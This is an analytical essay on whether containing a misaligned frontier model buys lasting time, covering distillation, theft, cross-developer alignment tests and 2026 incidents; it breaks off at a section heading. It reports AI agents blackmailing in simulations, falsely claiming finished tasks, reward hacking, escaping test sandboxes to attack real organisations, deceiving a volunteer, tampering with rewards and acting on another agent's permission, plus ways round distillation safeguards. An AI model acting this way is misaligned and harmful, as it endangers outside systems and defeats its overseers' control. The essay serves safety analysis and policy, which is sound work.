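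Giving up computing power is more dangerous against a rival of equal size. Two companies that start level have no sixteenfold advantage to protect them, and one that gave up half its computing power would eventually fall about three months behind the other, which is roughly the whole of a typical American lead. A delay in training sets a company back sooner, and Amodei had reason to call Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial". A policy that seems to give up little ground to China can therefore make a single company lose its place at the front.

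Even so, a company that holds its model back may keep some secrets it would otherwise lose. Rivals learn from a release that a new ability is possible, and they can test their own attempts against the released model. If the company says nothing, they might search in the wrong direction for longer. But a developer that has contained a model because it is misaligned will usually want to warn others, and to convince them it has to reveal something about what the model can do.

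### Have the developers stopped distillation?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and run classifiers, programs that look for suspicious patterns of requests, to catch attempts at extraction. Anthropic also charges for some requests that Claude recognises as distillation and refuses. The company says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

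These are the companies' own measurements, taken soon after the change, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards. But the safeguards cost Anthropic perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, which suggests it believes they have some effect.

Cutting the data a rival obtains by 90 per cent may not reduce what it learns by as much. Epoch's reviewer estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion, and a 99 per cent cut with 1 billion. Imitating a frontier model across many skills takes far more data than copying R1's mathematics, so the cut would probably hurt a rival, but one that chose its questions well could still learn a good deal.

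Rivals can also reach a model through resellers. ChinaTalk reports that "transfer stations" in a grey market sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some of these stations also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved substantially after training on the reconstructions.

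The safeguards are weakest for agentic coding. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, many of its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, happen on the programmer's own machine, where they are visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A rival can record the actions, run tests to check whether the code works, and train on whatever does.

Chinese developers will keep the gains they have already made. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each generation of distilled models locks in progress for the whole Chinese industry, and since most of those models are open-weight, other companies can build on them directly.

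If the curbs hold, the lead over China should lengthen. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months, which also reflects new limits on renting chips abroad. Anthropic has claimed that stricter chip controls and an end to distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from both policies. The 12-month figure is close to the Institute's 13 months. But if each doubling of relative computing power adds three and a quarter months, a 24-month lead would require a computing advantage of more than 160 to one, unless AI systems were speeding up American research by then.

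A longer lead of this kind also weakens the case for withholding, because delaying a release does little more to hold back followers who have already lost access to American outputs. Those followers may also do more original research, as Zhang wanted ByteDance to do.

### Theft

Stealing a model is much worse for the leader than distilling it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the whole model without a training run. This takes only as long as getting in, copying the files and finding enough chips to run them, instead of the months a distiller would need. Withholding a model or hiding its reasoning does not prevent theft, which becomes more attractive if distillation becomes harder.

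Restricted access can also fail in smaller ways. In April 2026, according to Security Management, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had limited to selected users because of its cyber abilities. A company can still cut off intruders who have access to a model but not its weights. Until it does, they can question the model, and with enough answers they can start to distil it.

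In the arrival calculation, theft of the weights cuts the lead to almost nothing, and it also raises q to 1 because the thief has the same model with the same misalignment. Protecting weights was among the main reasons Amodei gave for delaying Anthropic's next training run.

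## Do rivals' models misbehave in the same ways?

A rival that trains its own model, instead of stealing the leader's, may get different or milder faults. That makes q, the chance that its system is misaligned too, hard to estimate. The claim that every company's models have the same problem may mean that they behave alike in tests, that similar training produced the behaviour, or that they could do similar damage. Each of these meanings needs its own evidence, because two models might both cheat in tests for unrelated reasons, and only one might be skilled enough to break into a bank.

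### Tests across developers in 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study comparing 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The researchers put the models in simulated situations where they could pursue their goals only by doing something harmful. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage, according to the study's summary, which is reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use.

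The results show that models from several developers can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, recommend treating the results as "existence proofs" and not as measures of how misaligned each model is. Anthropic had to modify the test for OpenAI's reasoning models, and in that version o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. In the standard version, GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic built the scenarios around Claude's known faults, which may have made its own models look comparatively bad.

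That summer Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models. Anthropic used a program based on Claude to hold more than a thousand long conversations, starting from 250 invented situations. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but they saw worrying behaviour in all of them. Every model except o3 flattered its users to some degree. All of them occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the others to help with plainly harmful requests. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks that required tools.

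OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own models in 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one scenario, an agent gets an impossible programming task and can falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found "almost no difference between providers" in how often their models schemed on average. Results varied more between individual models, with o3 and Sonnet 4 scheming least, and o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on scheming more. But OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios against its own smaller models, so the similar averages are hard to interpret.

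Models with similar scores also failed in different ways. When OpenAI told models to act as tutors and then pressed them to break the tutoring rules, Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy but tended to accept a claim that the rules had changed, while o3 did the opposite. o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using such language. A monitor that works well on one company's models could therefore miss the same fault in another's.

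### The incidents of 2026

A year later, models from four American companies broke into real systems. The attack on Hugging Face, by far the largest case, began with one of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but one left a message for the others as early as 12 May. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents broke into outside systems to find the test's answers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

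OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Information about what happened in training during the preceding weeks therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and made the cases public on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

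Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. In one case, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one. Meta has also disclosed an incident. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) doesn't date it, but reports Meta's statement that its AI neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced cyberattack.

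These cases are weaker evidence of a fault shared by the models than the number of companies suggests. The Israeli security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Gemini escaped, and press reports also link it to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes Google's incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which said the same problem had affected the other companies. One contractor's mistake gave several companies' models the same opportunity. That mistake can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation.

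The misconfiguration also doesn't explain what the models did once they had internet access. Google says that Gemini mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped in each case before doing further damage. The company concluded that this was not misalignment and that it didn't need to announce the incidents. ETV Bharat reports, without giving a source, that Claude continued after realising it was accessing real companies. If that is right, models with much the same opportunity behaved differently. But Google was judging its own model, and the tasks may not have been equally difficult.

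A developer with no known incident may not have looked for one. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and Google's case became public because of a newspaper. The lack of similar reports about other developers is therefore poor evidence that their models behave better.

### One test, very different rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made a more direct comparison. In July 2026 it gave seven models hacking challenges in simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

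| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run was independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 50. But the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts an earlier one left behind, so the true difference could easily be smaller than sevenfold.

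The clean records of the other five models are weaker evidence of good behavior than they seem. These models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

In the most serious sequence, the Mythos 5 agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example so far of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

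AISI had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. These conditions make the rates a poor guide to ordinary use, but they don't explain the difference between the models unless Mythos 5 happened to get most of the faulty prompts.

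For a separate study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI searched the records of its hacking tests for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time, but how often and in what way varied widely. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, have a large influence on cheating. This is a problem for the erosion argument, which tends to rely on the assumption that a rival's model with equal abilities will have equal faults.

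### Do the faults have the same causes?

OpenAI has published the fullest account of how training produced the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a shortcut to the reward, known as reward hacking, does as well as one that solves the task properly, so training strengthens the shortcut. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that rewards had reinforced it.

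The agents also rarely gave up. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and agents meant to work alone picked up the habit. The agents then adopted one another's goals. In one exchange, an agent held back because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent wrote that it could.

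Other frontier developers probably face much of the same pressure. They also put a large share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and a grader that checks only the result will reward cheating at any company. In AISI's runs, too, the task was hard and the agent was persistent, and one agent, probably Mythos 5, publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Two companies' models may therefore have independently come to behave in similar ways, though that doesn't prove a similar cause.

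But developers can respond to this pressure differently. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. A company that had done this earlier might have an equally capable model that cheated much less. If a company copied OpenAI's team training but not these corrections, its model could behave worse than OpenAI's.

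### Can distillation pass misalignment on?

Distillation could also pass the teacher model's faults to the student, most simply by imitation. If a rival trains its model on all of Claude's coding sessions that pass their tests, the training data will include any in which Claude passed by cheating. The rival's model may also copy Claude's good habits, such as stopping to ask permission. These are inferences from how distillation works, not measured results.

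Researchers have also found subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that do not mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one example, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They reported that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

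Cloud and colleagues saw this effect only when the student and teacher shared a base model, the version that exists before fine-tuning. This is probably because the numbers reflect small changes in the teacher's parameters, and training on them pushes the student's parameters in the same direction only if both models started with the same parameters. If the effect occurred between any two models, filtering the data would give a distiller little protection, because even harmless text from a misaligned model could pass on the fault.

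That condition rules out the cases that matter most here. A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not meet it, and neither would OpenAI if it learned from Claude. The danger is greater within one company, when a misaligned model helps produce training data for a successor with the same base. It could also affect several small developers who fine-tune the same open-weight model. The effect may be narrower still, because the 2026 paper ties it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

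Distillation therefore makes a follower's model more likely to share the visible bad habits of the leader's model, but on this evidence it is unlikely to pass on a hidden aim from one company's model to another's.

### Could the rival's model do as much harm?

OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown software flaws to reach Hugging Face, and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic said that Claude used only basic techniques in its three cases. Claude's targets may have been easier, so this doesn't show that it was less able. Together, the incidents show that the same kind of misbehaviour can produce anything from a brief intrusion to a long attack, depending on the skill and number of the agents.

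Rivals' models should follow the leading developer's more closely in ability than in misbehaviour. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities was in effect an estimate of when a Chinese model could do the same things, whether or not it was already inclined to. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. That is plausible, though the prediction also makes the problem look less specific to OpenAI.

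How a company runs its model can matter more than which model it has. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A rival with an equally misaligned model but good monitoring might avoid such an attack. A company that runs thousands of agents with few checks is more dangerous to the public, even if its model misbehaves less often.

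In 2025 Anthropic tested one dangerous ability by asking models to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to testing software that handicapped OpenAI's models. They considered every model's success rate too low for acute concern. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, though models have advanced a great deal since then.

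### How much likeness to assume

None of the incidents shows that a model had a lasting hostile aim. OpenAI and Hugging Face both said, to Fortune (2026) or publicly, that the agents were trying to complete a test, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on its investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". AISI could not say when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. Even copies of the same model behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and refused to take part.

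An agent can do serious damage without being hostile, though, and one that attacks a company to pass a test is still misaligned. If the leader contained its model because of this fault, it should assume that a comparable rival model has the fault too. For this sort of overreach, a q of 0.9 or more seems reasonable, even allowing for the shared contractor, because AISI found cheating in every model it checked and intrusions have occurred at four companies.

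The differences in rates matter less for such incidents than they appear to. At the rates in AISI's hacking test, a thousand runs would produce about 210 incidents with Mythos 5 and about 30 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers run models under much stricter conditions, but they run them millions of times, so even the model with the lower rate would probably cause an incident fairly soon. The difference matters more for a rare harm that needs many bad decisions in a row, where a sevenfold lower rate could mean an accident several years from now instead of this year.

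If the leader has instead found signs of a lasting hidden aim, the evidence supports a much wider range of estimates. Nobody has shown that one frontier model has such an aim, let alone that several share it. An aim that arose from a training method used throughout the industry might well appear in a rival's model, while one that came from a mistake in a single company's training data probably would not. Any estimate from 0.2 to 0.8 would be defensible, though it would be a judgment rather than a measurement. With a rival three months behind and containment that holds for a year, the expected delay across that range varies from about five months to about ten.

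A developer could narrow the range by running its own tests on rivals' models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. But they tested only models that were already public, and Anthropic could not run tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. The system most likely to shorten the leader's time is one a rival has not yet released, and the leader cannot test that without the rival's cooperation.

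## What can be gained in the time that a rival cannot take away?

The delay from containment ends when a rival runs a misaligned model without limits, but the work the leader did during the delay can still be useful. The rival's model can't exploit software flaws that engineers have already repaired, and a training method that makes models less deceptive still works afterward. The leader may also have better tests by then, and a record of how its contained model fails, which other developers can compare with their own.

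Some of these gains depend on the rival's choices. A training method makes the rival's model safer only if the rival uses it, whereas a repaired program protects its users whatever the rival does.

### Repairing software

Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei writing in November 2026 that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He called the number representative of what AI was finding across the industry. Some of those flaws might have let a thief copy a model or let a contained model escape, so fixing them may have protected Anthropic's lead as well as its data.

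The figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many remain or how long the repairs took. Repairs to Anthropic's systems also don't protect a hospital or a bank from another company's model.

Security work on this scale also takes staff and time away from product development. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, so the effort took about as long as a typical lead over an American rival lasts.

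Open-source software matters more to the public because many organisations run the same code. Anthropic's models have searched a good deal of it, but repairs have been slow. By May the company had found more than 23,000 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (Shivam, *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*). By the end of November its disclosure programme covered 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, with 629 confirmed as patched (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). If the two counts of patches are comparable, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the rest of the 5,087 would take more than four years.

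Fixing flaws is slow mostly because people have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, contact the maintainers, then write and test a patch. A well-staffed organisation can work much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, according to The Decoder. A three-month lead could therefore let a developer help the largest software makers a lot, but it would do rather little for a project with two volunteers unless the developer also sent engineers or money.

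Repairs protect people from a rival's model only if that model would have found the same flaws. Anthropic says that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). This overlap makes each repair more useful, but it also means an unrepaired flaw won't stay secret for long.

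For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will therefore publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. Under the old deadline, a three-month lead could have run out before anyone outside the project knew there was a flaw to fix. The new deadline leaves users about two months of that lead to install a patch. But if the maintainers miss the deadline, publication could help someone use a rival's model to attack people still running the old version. Anthropic also expects some fixes to take longer, including those for critical infrastructure, where an attack might do the most damage.

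### Learning how the model fails

A developer can learn a lot about its own training in a few weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main models' reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, some because a model could cheat in them and others because the task was broken. It put the flagged environments back only after fixing them. Anthropic got this time by freezing one part of training, not by containing a model.

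Anthropic suspects that the work prevented more serious misconduct but admits that some flawed environments got through, sometimes because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings. Its models still broke into real systems during tests that year.

Anthropic later tested how much such environments matter by deliberately training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. The researchers then put the model into simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

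The experiment compared a model with an earlier version of it, so it is better evidence of a cause than a list of incidents. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often the trained model would have succeeded against real defences. But other companies also use reinforcement learning, and they can act on the finding without access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic also benefited from a rival's openness, because it built the simulations using details OpenAI had shared about its own incident.

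Noticing trouble early can also save a developer from a much larger repair. In February Anthropic noticed that a version of its Mythos model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the habit appeared. A rival that knew about this symptom could look for it in its own training records.

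Better tests are just as easy to pass on. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It has since added a hacking exercise that is misconfigured and can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model gives up or breaks them. Another company could build a similar exercise in days. It would catch the kind of overreach several companies' models have already shown, but it is less likely to catch a fault nobody has thought to test for.

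### Letting AI do the research

Human researchers may not get far in a few weeks, so a developer would want AI to do some of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 dealt with ten known faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

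Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could build on each other's results. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the small model on answers from a stronger one.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 94 per cent, for example, it would have closed 34 of the missing 40 points, or 85 per cent of the gap. For each fault, they combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method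 that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not been working towards. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the fault in simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

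The human result is not a fair measure of what experts can do. Twenty-eight researchers spent up to eight hours each on their proposals and could not revise them after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. The agents' speed and cost matter more than this comparison to a developer short of time. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average, and each agent cost around $4 an hour to run.

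The agents may not need much human direction either. Giving them a researcher's idea to start from made no difference to their results. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that agents did better than human researchers at a different task, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

None of this shows that two days of work could repair a misaligned frontier model. Most of the models treated had 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Longer runs on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters also reduced the faults, but they took a week. The ten faults were already well known and had public tests, but a model with a hidden aim might do well on every test. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

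### Can anyone trust a misaligned researcher?

If the contained model is misaligned, it could hold back its best research ideas or propose a method with a flaw that the tests don't catch. How much this matters depends on whether someone else can check the work.

Chen and colleagues chose faults for which a test, rather than a person's opinion, can show whether a fix has worked. A developer can try a proposed training method on a different model and measure the result, and engineers can read a software patch and attack it. But there is no good test yet for a model's long argument that its successor has no hidden aims, and a clever model might persuade its readers of something false.

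Work that can be checked still needs an independent checker. In the experiment, the monitor that read each agent's code before it ran was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. It might therefore have been inclined to overlook anything the agents tried to hide. A developer can instead use an older model that it understands better, or another company's model, but either may miss tricks that a more capable system could devise.

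This objection rules out much of the research a developer would most want, including most of what it would need to trust the contained model. It applies much less to patches, tests and training methods with measurable results. These are also the easiest to give to a rival, which could check them itself instead of trusting the leader.

### Would rivals use the methods?

Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them, and he built Anthropic's strategy partly on that idea. But a rival in a hurry may ignore them, and in Gan's simulations a leader's pause did little good when the rival did.

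Whether rivals adopt a safety method probably depends most on how much it would delay them or weaken their models. The fixes that Chen and colleagues tested took half an hour of training on one chip and left general ability largely intact, so a rival would have little reason to refuse them if they worked as well on full-size models. Companies also have commercial reasons to want better-behaved models. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a system that does what its developer intends is more useful to that developer. It is harder to persuade a company that is a month behind to spend a month rebuilding its training environments, and the least careful rival is likely to be the last to do so.

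Some alignment research also helps developers build more capable models, so publishing it could speed up the rivals the leader is worried about. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some such findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. But a method that the leader keeps from its rivals can't make their models safer. Publishing is probably the better choice for a fix for deception that takes few resources to apply, while a discovery that mainly makes training more efficient is better kept private.

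### How much can a developer attempt?

The results so far took between a few hours and a few months to produce. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what could be attempted with different amounts of time and political support.

| Plan | Support | Time for safety work | What it attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and slow, controlled progress |
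| B | US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort while the government protects the lead |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and imperfect handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | No lead set aside | Getting safety research out of AI with limited computing power, and preparing for a handoff |

A handoff here means letting AI systems take over safety research and most decisions about building their successors. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort and the priority is to win political support.

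He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments, and the differences between them don't measure the effect of extra time alone, because the plans with more time also have more people, money and authority. A company working under Plan D that gained two months would still have only a small team to use them.

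An American company that acts alone, with rivals rarely more than a few months behind, is at the lower end of Plan C at best. AI 2040, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is meant to gain far more time through its own Plan A. The United States and China would agree to ban very rapid progress through automated AI research, and each would verify that the other complied. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says AI would then far surpass humans by roughly 2040, instead of within a few years. The plan also calls for total research transparency, which should make it easier for every developer to use a safety method that one of them finds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the whole plan depends on the joint regime with China.

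AI 2040's alignment roadmap covers the case in which a responsible company has a lead of one to 12 months and no such agreement. The company would keep improving its models, even after the first sign of danger, until they were capable enough to take over safety research if it could trust them. It would then spend most of its lead trying to make them trustworthy.

The argument for delaying a pause is that better models make each month of it more productive. Suppose today's models don't speed up safety research and next year's would triple its speed. A three-month pause would yield three months' worth of research now and nine months' worth next year. The company would keep some of its lead in reserve, because the AI systems that take over will need time to build their successors carefully.

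Containment matters a great deal in this plan because the company has to get months of research out of a model it doesn't yet trust. The limits have to hold while thousands of copies run experiments and write code, which is far harder than locking the model away. Waiting to pause also exposes the company to more dangerous models. The roadmap allows an earlier pause if the company's controls look too weak for the next generation, or if its lead is unusually long. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, even if the leading company is responsible.

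Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan is for an imaginary responsible developer he calls Magma. Magma tries either to get AI to do safety research better than its human staff or to secure a long pause that other developers join. If it can do neither safely before its lead runs out, its remaining option is to give up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

A company that no longer had to stay ahead could move all its computing power to safety research and give the results to whoever was leading. Governments would also find it hard to dismiss its warnings as marketing. But the new leader might ignore its methods, and few chief executives would willingly let a competitor overtake them. An executive who believed rivals would waste the research would also have a convenient reason to keep racing.

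### When a partial fix makes release more likely

The leader's research might also only partly succeed. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it but still too dangerous for society. This can happen because the developer bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model is worth 1 unit both to its developer and to society, and that in a disaster the developer would lose 10 units and society 100. The developer gains on average from release if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 1 per cent. At 20 per cent, the developer keeps the model contained. If several months of research cut the risk to 5 per cent, the developer releases the model because it expects to gain half a unit, but society expects to lose 4. Society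 is then worse off than if the model had stayed contained, even though the research made the model safer.

Competition widens the valley by making release worth more to the developer. If release also kept customers from leaving for a rival, and so was worth 2 units to the developer instead of 1, the developer would release the model at any risk below 20 per cent. A developer is therefore likely to become less willing to keep its model contained just as a rival catches up and the research starts to show results.

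A mistaken belief that the model is safe, which Guest and colleagues call a false sense of security, could cause the same harm. In the example, a developer that cared about society's losses as much as its own would still release a model with a 5 per cent risk if its tests estimated the risk at 0.5 per cent. This worry is realistic, because Anthropic's audits missed serious misalignment in 2026. It is one reason Guest and colleagues want developers to remain able to withdraw a system after release.

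The valley is a danger mainly for developers that would otherwise hold back. A reckless rival that would release its model anyway at a 20 per cent risk does less harm if it adopts a method that cuts the risk to 5 per cent. In the example, society's expected loss falls from 19 units to 4. Sharing methods with such a rival therefore clearly helps, unless the methods also speed up its work. A cautious rival is a harder case, because the same method might persuade it to release a model that it would have kept contained.

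For the valley itself, Guest and colleagues recommend rules that bring the developer's decision closer to society's interest, such as a licensing system that lets regulators block a deployment. They also want fewer developers to be able to deploy dangerous systems on their own, and strong security so that reckless developers can't steal a model. A single company could set its own release threshold before the research begins, based on the harm to everyone and not only to itself, but it would still have to keep to it once a rival was selling a similar model.

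## Can evidence from one developer make the others slow down?

Evidence of misalignment in the leading developer's contained model might persuade rivals to contain theirs. The leader's containment would then still buy time after the rivals caught up. For this to happen, the leader has to detect the misalignment, disclose it and convince its rivals that it is real, and the rivals have to act.

If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success, an invented figure, all four would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. In the arrival calculation, with a rival three months behind and a q of 0.9, that 24 per cent chance would raise the expected delay from 3.9 months to 5.8, provided the rival's containment held as long as the leader's. Even if the steps usually failed, they could add far more expected delay than another month of sandboxing, which adds about three days.

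### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer can disclose only the incidents it has noticed. Before July 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records from its hacking tests, after the tests had ended, so it didn't notice its first intrusions when they happened.

A developer that notices a problem has commercial reasons to say little about it. A useful account of a misaligned model explains what the model can do and how training made it misaligned, and competitors would like to know both. Customers may also leave if they learn about the problem.

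If the model has broken into someone's computers, the victim's lawyers can use an honest account from the developer as an admission. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The victims may want secrecy too. Anthropic promised in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) to publish one lightly redacted transcript, and held back the rest to protect the organisations Claude had entered.

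Early disclosures can also mislead. For a month, most people outside OpenAI believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The technology newsletter Platformer repeated this and corrected it after the outside investigation in August found that the agents could already work out the answers. The agents were worried about how the automated scorer would judge their transcripts. A rival that relied on the first account might have secured its answer keys without changing its scoring system.

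### Why rivals might not be convinced

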